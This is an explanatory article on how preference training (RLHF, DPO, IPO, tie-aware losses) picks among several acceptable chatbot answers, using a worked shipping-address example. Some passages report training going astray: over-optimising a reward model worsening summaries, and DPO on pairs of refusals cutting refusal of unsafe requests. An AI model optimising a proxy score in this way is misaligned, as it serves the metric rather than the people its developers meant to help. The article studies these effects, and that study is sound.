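# How preference training chooses among several acceptable model responses

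## Acceptable answers, preferred answers and the training stages involved

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. People, or sometimes another model, compare two answers to the same request and mark one as better. Training then makes answers like the better one more likely. Developers use these methods to reduce errors and harmful replies, but many requests have several correct answers that differ only in length, tone or layout. Training on comparisons between such answers favours one kind over the others.

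A small example shows the situation. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), a guide for software developers, includes among its sample customer-service questions "Can I change the shipping address for my order?" Suppose that the shop accepts changes until the parcel leaves its warehouse, and that a model could give any of these answers:

- (A) One sentence: "Yes, until the parcel leaves our warehouse: open Orders, select the order and choose Edit address."
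- (B) A numbered list: "You can change it until the parcel leaves our warehouse. 1. Open Orders. 2. Select the order. 3. Choose Edit address."
- (C) A warm paragraph: "Of course, and thanks for getting in touch! As long as the parcel hasn't left our warehouse, just open Orders, select the order and choose Edit address. If anything goes wrong, write back and we'll gladly help."

All three are correct, and a customer who follows any of them will manage to change the address.

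### From text prediction to preference training

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, which is the request and any accompanying text. Any exact wording has a tiny probability, so it helps to group answers by kind. For example, a model might produce answers like A 20% of the time, answers like B 50%, answers like C 25%, and everything else, including mistakes, 5%. Each stage of training shifts these percentages.

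Pretraining on a huge body of text gives a model most of its knowledge but does not teach it to answer questions. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares two models' responses to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, with only pretraining, produces the right name and then continues into unrelated scraps of web text. Tülu 3 405B, with further training, gives the name and the dates of the president's two terms, then stops.

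Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), usually the next stage, trains a model to reproduce demonstrated answers to prompts, token by token. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts at this stage to make InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method became standard.

The next stage is collecting comparisons. A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one that someone has marked as chosen and one marked as rejected. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors, called labelers, rank four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. A labeler who ranked the shipping answers in the order B, A, C would supply three pairs.

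A reward model learns from such pairs to give any answer a numerical score. In the usual design, the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, called the reward margin, determines the predicted chance that a person will choose the higher-scoring one. A margin of 0 gives a 50% chance, and a margin of 1 gives about 73%. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The scores therefore have no built-in threshold for an acceptable answer. Even if a reward model perfectly predicted how labelers rank A, B and C, its scores would not show whether any of the three was good enough to send.

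In the classic form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty discourages drift from the reference model, a frozen copy usually taken after SFT. A setting called beta (β) controls the strength of the penalty, and a low β allows larger changes. The penalty matters because the reward model only approximates people's judgments. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that, when training models to summarise Reddit posts, pushing too hard for a high score eventually made the summaries worse.

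Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Its classification-style loss raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model.

### What a comparison adds to a demonstration

If the SFT data contain the shipping question once, with answer A, training raises the probability of A. Because probabilities add up to one, the combined probability of the other answers falls. These include B and C, but also a reply that sends the customer to a page that does not exist. Nothing in the example distinguishes the correct alternatives from the wrong one. It also doesn't show whether the person who wrote A cared about brevity or wrote the first thing that came to mind.

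If A is the chosen answer in a pair and C the rejected one, the label records that somebody thought A better than a plausible alternative for this prompt. As the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka stresses, this does not make C wrong or A the only valid answer. The label also doesn't show why A was preferred, since C is both longer and warmer. A developer who wanted to teach only brevity would do better to pair A with an equally plain answer of twice the length.

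This applies to single demonstrations, but a thousand like A would teach a model to answer in one sentence, so Raschka recommends preference training only where SFT has left a measurable failure that pairs capture well. Comparisons still have a practical advantage because, as Lambert observes, people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Comparisons also apply to whole answers, including properties such as length and warmth, while SFT works on one token at a time.

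### Acceptable, preferred, and preferred by whom

A response is acceptable if it meets the hard requirements of being correct, safe and in any format the request demands. A preferred response is one that somebody likes better than the alternative. A, B and C are all acceptable, and which one is preferred depends on whose preference counts. A customer reading on a phone may prefer A, a customer who finds websites confusing may prefer B, and the shop's marketing department may prefer C.

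*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for reward models, uses scoring that accounts for the difference between acceptable and preferred answers. The request "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers and countless wrong ones. To do well, a reward model must score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers must be larger than the spread among the correct ones. Training against a reward model that scored violet far above green would push a language model towards violet, even though both answers are equally correct.

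Evaluators can record whether an answer is acceptable separately from how much they prefer it. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rate overall quality from 1 to 7 and also answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer satisfied a constraint in the instruction and whether it was inappropriate for a customer assistant. The rankings that trained the reward model did not separate the two judgments. The researchers prioritized helpfulness in those rankings, but asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A chosen answer can therefore be unacceptable. Lambert notes that "chosen" means better than the alternatives shown, and that the answers in a comparison may all be correct or all be incorrect.

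Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences used in training were mostly those of about 40 contractors and the researchers who instructed them, rather than "human values" in any broader sense. When a prompt came from someone else, the labelers also had to guess what its writer had wanted. Labelers' preferences can also differ from those of the researchers. In an earlier summarisation project, described in OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), the researchers asked labelers to ensure accuracy. The labelers favoured summaries that copied whole sentences from the source, so the models learned to copy. Training had worked as designed, on preferences that the researchers did not share. OpenAI's later summarisation report concedes that the method cannot determine what the desired behaviour should be.

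A developer can also set a policy for who decides what. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. An earlier edition, outlined in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, covered limits on harm under one heading and default warmth and formatting under others. The October 2026 edition drops much of the detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, businesses that build on the model direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both. Under this policy, the shop may choose a cheerful house style, but a customer who asks for only the steps should normally get only those. Not every customer will say this explicitly, and OpenAI wants its models to understand people's intentions where instructions don't cover the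 situation, according to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

### Hard cases

If A is shortened to "Open Orders, select the order and choose Edit address," every word is still true, but a customer whose parcel left this morning may believe that the new address will apply, and the parcel will go to the old one. If the customer needs that warning, the shortened answer is unacceptable, even if a labeler likes its brevity. The form that Ouyang and colleagues used had an item that covered omissions as well, since it applied both to answers that encourage violence or self-harm and to answers that fail to discourage them. It is hard to decide which warnings are necessary, and until the shop does, two reasonable labelers can disagree about whether the short version is a matter of style or a mistake.

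Suppose the question comes instead from the shop's own software, which expects JSON, a text format with named fields that programs can read. Answer C would please most customers, but the software cannot use it. Whether an answer is acceptable therefore depends on the request. OpenAI's Model Spec (2024) accommodated both people and programs. It allowed a message to go to a named function as JSON, and its "interactive" setting changed several defaults for response style.

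A response that breaks a required format is easy to mistake for an acceptable but less preferred one. Raschka illustrates preference with two correct explanations of gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a model's parameters. One keeps to a requested limit of two sentences, and the other runs to a page. If the user did set that limit, the long explanation fails a requirement, and training on the pair teaches the model to follow instructions at least as much as to prefer short answers.

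Some answers can't be ranked. Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different model, and asks how anyone would tell which is better. A tie is a comparison in which the judge finds neither answer better. Whether a dataset contains any ties depends partly on the rating scale. A five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" has a tie in the middle. Some early RLHF work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so labelers who saw no difference still had to choose one answer.

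Votes can split evenly because people disagree as well as because they are indifferent. Half the customers may firmly want B while the other half firmly want C. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. It is impossible to tell from that figure alone how much of the remaining disagreement came from near-ties, differences in taste or carelessness.

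### What a program can check

A developer can often write down the hard requirements before seeing any answers, and a program can apply them to every answer in the same way. It can check whether a reply is valid JSON, or whether the address in it matches the one the customer typed. Malik and colleagues used small verifier functions to check instructions such as answering without the letter "u". Lambert describes how developers can make preference pairs without a human judge, by pairing an answer that obeys a constraint with one that ignores it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains models on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems or code with tests.

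A program can also measure style features, which are properties of an answer's form such as its length or number of emoji. It can establish that C is longer than A, but whether longer is better here depends on the reader. To judge that, the developer needs people's verdicts or a reward model that predicts them.

Not every hard requirement is easy to check with a program. For the safety portion of their tests, Malik and colleagues used written rubrics, a language model as judge and a manual check of every example. The missing warning in the shipping answer is a similar case, because a program can search for the word "warehouse", but a good reply might say "before we post it" instead.

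### When the model acts in steps

In the InstructGPT set-up, the model receives one prompt, gives one answer and gets one score. An agent is a model that repeatedly takes an action, such as calling a tool, and receives the result as an observation before choosing its next action. The full sequence of observations and actions in one run is called a trajectory. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent's actions into text, which doesn't change the outside world, and structured actions, which fetch information from it or change it.

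A shipping agent might look up the order, confirm that the parcel is still in the warehouse, send the new address to the shop's order system and then write to the customer. The choice between a sentence, a list and a warm paragraph concerns only the last step. If the agent sent the wrong address to the order system, no closing message will correct it. The earlier steps also leave room for choice, since the agent could reasonably ask the customer to confirm the address before changing anything, or change it and report back. *Agentic-DPO* (2026), which describes a training method for agents, notes that even a single decision can have several valid textual forms.

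Judging an agent's run is harder than judging a single reply. *StepOPSD* (2026) describes the standard approach, in which a single reward at the end applies equally to every token the agent produced, even though one malformed query may have ruined the run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a failed 50-step run, where the trainer has to work out which step caused the failure. Comparing two runs raises the same difficulty as comparing A with C, but the runs differ in many more ways. The label shows which run somebody preferred, but not which steps made it better.

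## What the theory predicts about the choice

Suppose 100 people compare two answers to the shipping question, and 60 prefer A, the single sentence, to B, the numbered list. After SFT, the model writes a sentence like A 20% of the time and a list like B 50% of the time. The standard theory of preference optimisation predicts an exact ratio of sentences to lists after further training. That ratio depends on the votes, the SFT percentages and, very heavily, β.

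### From votes to rewards

The theory starts from a model of choice that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. With $r_a$ and $r_b$ as the rewards of two answers, it supplies the formula that turns a reward margin into a predicted choice:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a}+e^{r_b}} = \sigma(r_a - r_b)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The odds that $a$ beats $b$ are $e^{r_a - r_b}$. A vote of 60 to 40 has odds of 1.5, which means a reward margin of $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41.

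The Bradley-Terry model places all answers on one scale, so it cannot represent a cycle in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also does not account for how much each person cares. If the 40 people who want the list would struggle without it, while the other 60 only slightly prefer brevity, the margin is still 0.41.

In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) treat Bradley-Terry as the two-answer case of the multinomial logit model, which economists use for choices among several products. In that model, the share of people who pick an answer from a set is proportional to $e^r$. If 45 people out of 100 pick A, 30 pick B and 25 pick C, A's margin over B is again $\ln 1.5$. Tang and Feng derive training losses that directly use a choice among several answers, whereas the InstructGPT researchers broke their rankings into pairs.

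### The best trade-off between reward and drift

Given the rewards, RLHF looks for the distribution over answers, $\pi$, that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the trained model from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the trained model favours answers that the reference model seldom gives. Exactly one distribution achieves the maximum:

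$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof that $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective. Dividing the objective by β and collecting the logarithms gives $\log Z$ minus the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. Since $\log Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, the objective is largest when the KL divergence is smallest. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$.

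The proof doesn't require the reward to come from people. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies the same formula to RLVR, where a program supplies the reward, and interprets it as a generalised form of Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior belief and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence.

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes $Z$ and leaves the result that matters most for choices among acceptable answers:

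$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} \times e^{(r_a-r_b)/\beta}$$

Under this objective, if two answers have equal rewards, the last factor is 1, and the odds between them stay the same as after SFT at every β. If the shipping model were trained with a program that awards 1 to any correct answer and 0 to any wrong one, mistakes would almost disappear at a low β. But A, B and C would remain in the proportions 20 to 50 to 25, because the reward doesn't depend on style.

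### Sixty votes to forty

When the rewards follow the Bradley-Terry model, the last factor is the odds of the vote raised to the power $1/\beta$. The SFT odds of a sentence over a list are 2 to 5. At β = 0.1, a 60-to-40 vote for the sentence multiplies these odds by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, raising them to about 23 to 1. At β = 1, the same vote multiplies them by only 1.5, raising them to 3 to 5, so the list remains more common. If the vote is evenly split, the odds stay at 2 to 5 for both values of β.

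The table shows how many sentences the optimal model would write for each list.

| Votes for the sentence | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 55 of 100 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 60 of 100 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 23 |
| 75 of 100 | 1.2 | 3.6 | about 23,600 |

β determines whether a large shift toward the sentence is worthwhile. If we consider only the sentence and the list, moving their odds from 2:5 to 23:1 raises the average reward by about 0.27 and produces a KL divergence of about 1.04. The penalty is β times that divergence, so it is only 0.10 at β = 0.1, less than the gain, but 1.04 at β = 1, far more than the gain. The sentence becomes more likely than the list only when β falls below about 0.44.

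If SFT had made the two answers equally likely, a β of 1 would reproduce the vote, with 60 sentences for every 40 lists. Lower values exaggerate the majority. With the three-way vote of 45, 30 and 25, the optimal model at β = 0.1 would give A in about 96% of its correct answers, B in about 4% and C in about 0.3%. The model would rarely give B or C, even though more than half the voters chose one of them. Collecting representative votes is therefore not enough for a developer who wants the model's answers to reflect a divided public.

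These figures depend on the scale of the rewards as well as on β, because doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β. The calculation also treats every answer of one kind as equally good. If some numbered lists are much better than others, training favours the better ones too, and the total probability of a list depends on the whole range of rewards.

### Whether the objective itself removes variety

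GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use the same odds formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to argue that common training settings make a narrow range of answers optimal. By this argument, a model that loses variety may have optimised its objective correctly. A "mode" in the title is a cluster of likely answers, and "collapse" means that nearly all the probability ends up in one cluster.

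GX-Chen and colleagues argue that small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability when β is low. At 0.001, their example of a low setting, a 60-to-40 vote would multiply the odds by a number with 177 digits. If the rewards are equal, the reference model's imbalance persists, so a correct but rare answer stays rare relative to a correct and common one. Lowering β further does not change this, and measuring the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which many researchers had expected to preserve variety, does not reliably help either.

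*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a paper on scoring steps of reasoning, draws what looks like the opposite conclusion from the same optimum, that the KL penalty prevents collapse. It reasons that if the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability, so does the optimal model. The mathematics is sound, but it rules out only probabilities of exactly zero. That guarantee does little for a user who would see one list for every 23,600 sentences.

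*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards a single answer to the average-reward term of the objective. Maximising that term alone favours putting all the probability on the best answer, however small its lead, and the KL term only resists this. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that the model learns to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. This suits tasks whose rewards have a natural zero. Bradley-Terry rewards have none, so a developer would first have to choose one.

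The remedy from GX-Chen and colleagues keeps the usual objective and changes the rewards. By the odds formula, A and B become equally likely when A's reward exceeds B's by $\beta \ln(0.5/0.2)$, or about 0.09 at β = 0.1. Their method raises the rewards of good but rare answers in this way, using a good and common answer as the anchor. It still needs a definition of "good", which the checker can supply for a mathematics problem but the reward model's scores cannot supply for the shipping question. Experiments are needed to show whether trained models actually lose variety.

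### How DPO aims at the same optimum

Computing $Z$ would mean adding up a term for every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues avoided this by solving the formula for the reward instead:

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

The term with $Z$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. For a chosen answer $w$ and a rejected answer $l$, the reward margin of the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, is therefore

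$$m = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person picks $w$ with probability $\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the reward of $w$ minus the reward of the other response. DPO defines these rewards using the language model's own probabilities. It trains the model to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible by minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(m)$ over the preference pairs.

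The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the model's parameters θ is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(w) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(l)\big]$$

Each training step moves against the gradient, so it pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ sets the size of the push. It starts at one half, because the trained model and the reference model are identical at first, and falls to about 0.12 once the margin $m$ reaches 2. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

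Of the 100 votes, 60 push A up relative to B, each with weight $\sigma(-m)$, and 40 push A down, each with weight $\sigma(m)$. They balance when $\sigma(m) = 0.6$, at a margin $m$ of 0.41. With β = 0.1, the log-odds of A over B have then risen by about 4.1, which multiplies the odds by 58 and brings them to 23 to 1, as before. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that DPO and RLHF share an optimum even when people's choices do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, as long as some finite set of rewards fits the votes best.

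### When every label points the same way

That condition fails if all 100 people choose A. With no labels favoring B, the loss $-\log\sigma(m)$ keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimizes it. In the limit, B's probability is zero. Changing β does not prevent this, because β affects only how far the probabilities must move to produce a given margin, and here the margin has no limit.

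Unanimous votes are common in small samples. If 80% of customers prefer A, three randomly chosen raters will all pick it about half the time, and a pair with only one label is always unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF with a separate reward model may be less affected by unanimous votes in practice, because developers usually regularise the reward model. This keeps its scores finite, so the language model stays closer to its reference. DPO has no separate reward model and therefore lacks this protection.

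They propose a different loss, identity preference optimisation (IPO). DPO's objective in effect rewards the log-odds of winning a comparison, which grow without limit as a vote approaches unanimity. IPO rewards the probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1. For each pair, the loss is proportional to

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(w)}{\pi_\theta(l)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

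IPO's setting τ plays the role that β plays in DPO. If everyone chooses A, the loss is lowest when training has multiplied the SFT odds by $e^{1/(2\tau)}$, which gives about 0.66 sentences per list for τ = 1 and about 59 for τ = 0.1. If the vote is 60 to 40, IPO at τ = 0.1 gives only about 1.1 sentences per list, against 23 for DPO at β = 0.1. But τ and β aren't on the same scale, so this doesn't mean that IPO always changes the odds less than DPO.

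Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on three abstract options, with one comparison of each pair. DPO drove the option that won both its comparisons towards a probability of 1 at every setting of τ, while IPO stayed near the reference when τ was high. These were toy problems with three adjustable numbers, and the paper leaves language models to future work.

IPO's fixed target margin may also be too small to reverse the reference model's ranking, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out. In the shipping example, even if every vote goes to the sentence, the model still produces the list more often unless τ is below about 0.55.

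IPO's optimum also depends on which answers the developer compares. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) separates the effect of this sampling from that of the reference model. Suppose the raters also compare A and B with C, and A beats C 90% of the time while B beats C half the time. If all three answers appear equally often, A's average advantage over B doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. At τ = 0.1, the factor multiplying the odds of A over B rises from 2.7 to 7.4, even though the raters' preference between A and B hasn't changed.

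### Training on ties

Ordinary DPO has no way to record that a rater sees no difference between A and B. Developers often discard such pairs. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that Meta's Llama 3 developers dropped pairs whose answers were too similar. Chen and colleagues instead replaced the Bradley-Terry model inside DPO with two older models that allow ties.

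The Rao-Kupper model (1967) assumes that people notice a difference only when it passes a threshold $\alpha$. Answer $a$ then wins with probability $\sigma(r_a - r_b - \alpha)$, $b$ wins with probability $\sigma(r_b - r_a - \alpha)$, and the remaining probability goes to ties. The Davidson model (1970) makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities, which preserves the ratio of wins that Bradley-Terry would predict. Chen and colleagues set the tie parameter in both models so that two equally good answers tie half the time. With a reward margin of 0.41 in favor of $a$, the Rao-Kupper version predicts 33% wins for $a$, 18% for $b$ and 48% ties.

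The new losses still widen the margin for pairs with a winner, but they pull it towards zero for ties. A margin of zero means the odds match those of the reference model, so labelling A and B as a tie trains the model to keep the 2-to-5 ratio from SFT rather than make the two responses equally common.

Chen and colleagues tested the idea on translation and summarisation. A 7-billion-parameter model produced 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic quality metric scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different ones with the closest scores formed a tied pair. The Chinese-to-English set had about 16,000 clear and tied pairs. For summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers first trained a model with DPO, then treated the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt as a tie, which gave about 14,000 ties.

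Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO training, with one answer labeled the winner arbitrarily or by a slim margin, reduced performance at nearly every distance from the reference model. Models trained on the same data with the Rao-Kupper or Davidson loss performed about as well as DPO models trained only on clear pairs, and they stayed closer to the reference model.

The effect on unseen translations is more relevant to choices between acceptable answers. After DPO on clear pairs alone, at β = 0.1, the margins on new tied pairs averaged 0.7 but had a standard deviation of 13.2. A margin of 13 implies near certainty about which answer is better, so the model had acquired strong preferences, in both directions, between translations of almost equal quality. With the Rao-Kupper loss and ties in the data, the average was 0.0 and the standard deviation 1.3. This is good evidence that leaving ties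 out is harmful, although a metric and a trained model chose the ties. A tie might mean something different when human raters can't choose between a sentence and a list.

### How a chosen answer can become less likely

The DPO and IPO losses depend on the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers in a pair. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that neither loss keeps the probability of an individual answer close to its reference value. Suppose the pairs contain only A and B. A model that gives A 67% and B 2.9% has the required odds of 23 to 1, but a model that gives A 2.3% and B 0.1% has the same odds and the same loss, even though everything else, including mistakes, takes up 97.6%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique solution when the comparisons cover every answer the reference model can give, but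 no dataset covers every possible string of text. They also show that without this coverage there can be more than one solution.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the chosen answer becomes less probable even though training widens its lead over the rejected one. They demonstrated it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely. Across their models and word pairs, the chosen word's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96.

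Words and sentences with similar internal representations share parameters in a language model, so lowering the probability of a rejected answer also lowers that of a chosen answer that resembles it. The features the two answers share largely cancel out in the update, which then follows the direction in which their representations differ. Other text whose representation lies in that direction gains probability, even if its meaning is quite different. For example, "No" and "Never" both express refusal, so the difference between them may point towards "Yes".

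Pairs of acceptable answers are often similar in this way, since they convey the same facts. Razin and colleagues built a similarity score from the model's internal representations and trained on groups of 512 pairs, with scores that differed between groups. The higher the score, the more the probability of the chosen answers fell, while in the lowest-scoring group it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the effect. In high-scoring pairs the rejected answer was often the longer one, and a rater who likes brevity produces pairs of this kind.

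In their most worrying experiment, the researchers made models refuse unsafe requests less often by training them mostly on choices between two acceptable refusals. They sampled pairs of replies to unsafe requests from models that already refused most of them, and marked refusals as better than compliance. For more than 70% of the prompts, both replies were refusals, and a reward model picked the winner. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Results were similar when the researchers chose at random between replies of the same type.

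Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity prevented the decline. Adding an SFT term that directly raises the chosen answer's probability also prevented it, but increased refusals less. Razin and colleagues caution that DPO often improves general instruction-following, so in many ordinary cases the displaced probability probably goes to comparably good answers. In the shipping example, it might go to a differently worded sentence instead of A, which would do no harm.

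*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a related mechanism, the squeezing effect. When training lowers the probability of an unlikely answer, most of the freed probability goes to whichever answer was already most likely. Suppose a simplified model has four possible outputs: A at 20%, B at 50%, C at 25% and mistakes at 5%. One sizeable step that only pushes C down could bring it to about 10%, while B would rise to about 67% and A would fall to just under 20%. If A is the chosen response, DPO also pushes it up, which in this simplified model would more than make up for the loss. In a real language model, the two pushes act through many tokens and shared parameters, so the upward push may not fully offset the loss.

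To check this, Ren and Sutherland tracked the probabilities of many kinds of answer while training small Pythia and Qwen models on two public preference datasets. During DPO, the chosen answers, the rejected answers and rephrasings of both all became less likely. The probability shifted to the tokens that were already most likely at each step, and their average log-probability rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The most likely text isn't necessarily text that anyone preferred, and they suggest that this shift may explain why some models repeat phrases after DPO.

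The effect is strongest when the rejected answer was already unlikely, as often happens when another model or a person wrote it. On-policy data avoids some of the problem because the model is more likely to produce those answers itself. Ren and Sutherland also tried running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO. With ChatGPT as judge, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons against the usual method before DPO and 69% after four passes of DPO. This remedy first teaches the model answers that DPO will then discourage, which is reasonable if they are good answers anyway, as B and C are.

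Researchers have not settled on a single explanation for squeezing. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* attributes it to training updates that lower a response's probability. The effects of these updates grow fastest where the loss curves most sharply, so the paper adapts a training method that seeks flatter regions.

### From the optimum to a trained model

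The 23-to-1 figure is correct only if the true level of support for the sentence is 60%. With a sample of 100 voters, a result of 60 to 40 is compatible with true support from about 50% to 70%, by the usual 95% standard. At β = 0.1, those limits correspond to factors from barely above 1 to about 4,000, because a low β magnifies sampling error along with the preference.

Training also stops after a limited number of steps. If it stopped when the logarithm of the odds had moved only half the required distance, the model would write about 3 sentences for each list. Two developers with the same data and the same β could end up with visibly different styles because one trained for longer or used larger steps. The formula gives the final probabilities for a model that can set each answer's probability freely, and the experiments on displacement show that the probabilities in real models may change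 differently during training.

The model's behaviour on new prompts is harder to predict, because the formula applies to one prompt at a time. Nobody has voted on answers to "Can I change my delivery date?", so the trained model's response depends on what it learned from other questions. Votes for A over B could teach it to be brief, to avoid numbered lists or to begin with "Yes". All three would fit the votes on the shipping question equally well, but they would lead to different answers when a customer needs ten steps to set up a router.

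This spread may follow similarities that people don't notice. When Ren and Sutherland measured how SFT on one answer changed the probabilities of others, their models treated all of ChatGPT's responses as closely related, regardless of meaning. If the sentences in a preference dataset came mostly from one model and the lists from another, training that favored one format could also favor the phrasing of the model that wrote it.

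## What people choose: evidence from votes, ratings and surveys

The 60 to 40 vote in the shipping example was invented, but the website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, collects real votes. Anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models side by side, and vote for one, declare a tie or reject both. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) analysed 128,317 votes on English-language prompts from 2024 and 2025 to estimate how much people value accuracy and style. Voters picked a winner in about 69% of comparisons, declared a tie in 17% and rejected both answers in 15%.

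### What wins a vote

A voter who picks a list over a sentence may like lists, or may have noticed a mistake in the sentence. To separate these explanations, Fradkin and colleagues measured thirteen style features of every answer: its length, its reading ease, the number of numbered lists, bullet lists, headers and bold passages, whether it had a table, emoji or a link, and whether it sounded positive, negative, assertive or tentative. They also had a language model, GLM 5.2, score each answer's factual accuracy from 0 to 10, with instructions to ignore style and helpfulness.

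The researchers then fitted a choice model that extends Bradley-Terry. An answer's reward is a weighted sum of its accuracy, its style features and the model that wrote it, with weights that differ between voters. The researchers assumed that voters' tastes for each style feature follow a normal distribution, and estimated its average and spread. If a voter doesn't reject both answers, the reward margin between them sets the chance of winning, as before.

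A voter with average tastes prefers an answer with a perfect accuracy score to an otherwise identical one with a score of 7 only 57% of the time. An answer can score 7 with a minor error or an unsupported claim. Serious errors affect the choice much more. The same voter prefers an answer with a score of 7 to one with a score of 3 in 73% of cases.

An answer one standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time. One standard deviation is probably about a threefold difference in length, since answers were 81 tokens long at the tenth percentile and 1,700 at the ninetieth. So once an answer is mostly right, a large change in length affects the average voter's choice about as much as removing the last errors.

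The table converts the estimates into win rates for an answer with a feature against an otherwise identical answer without it. The outer columns show the win rates among voters whose liking for the feature is one standard deviation below or above the average, or at about the 16th and 84th percentiles.

| Feature | Voter with low liking | Average voter | Voter with high liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation longer | 52% | 60% | 67% |
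| Table | 35% | 54% | 72% |
| Emoji | 29% | 52% | 75% |
| Link | 17% | 49% | 81% |

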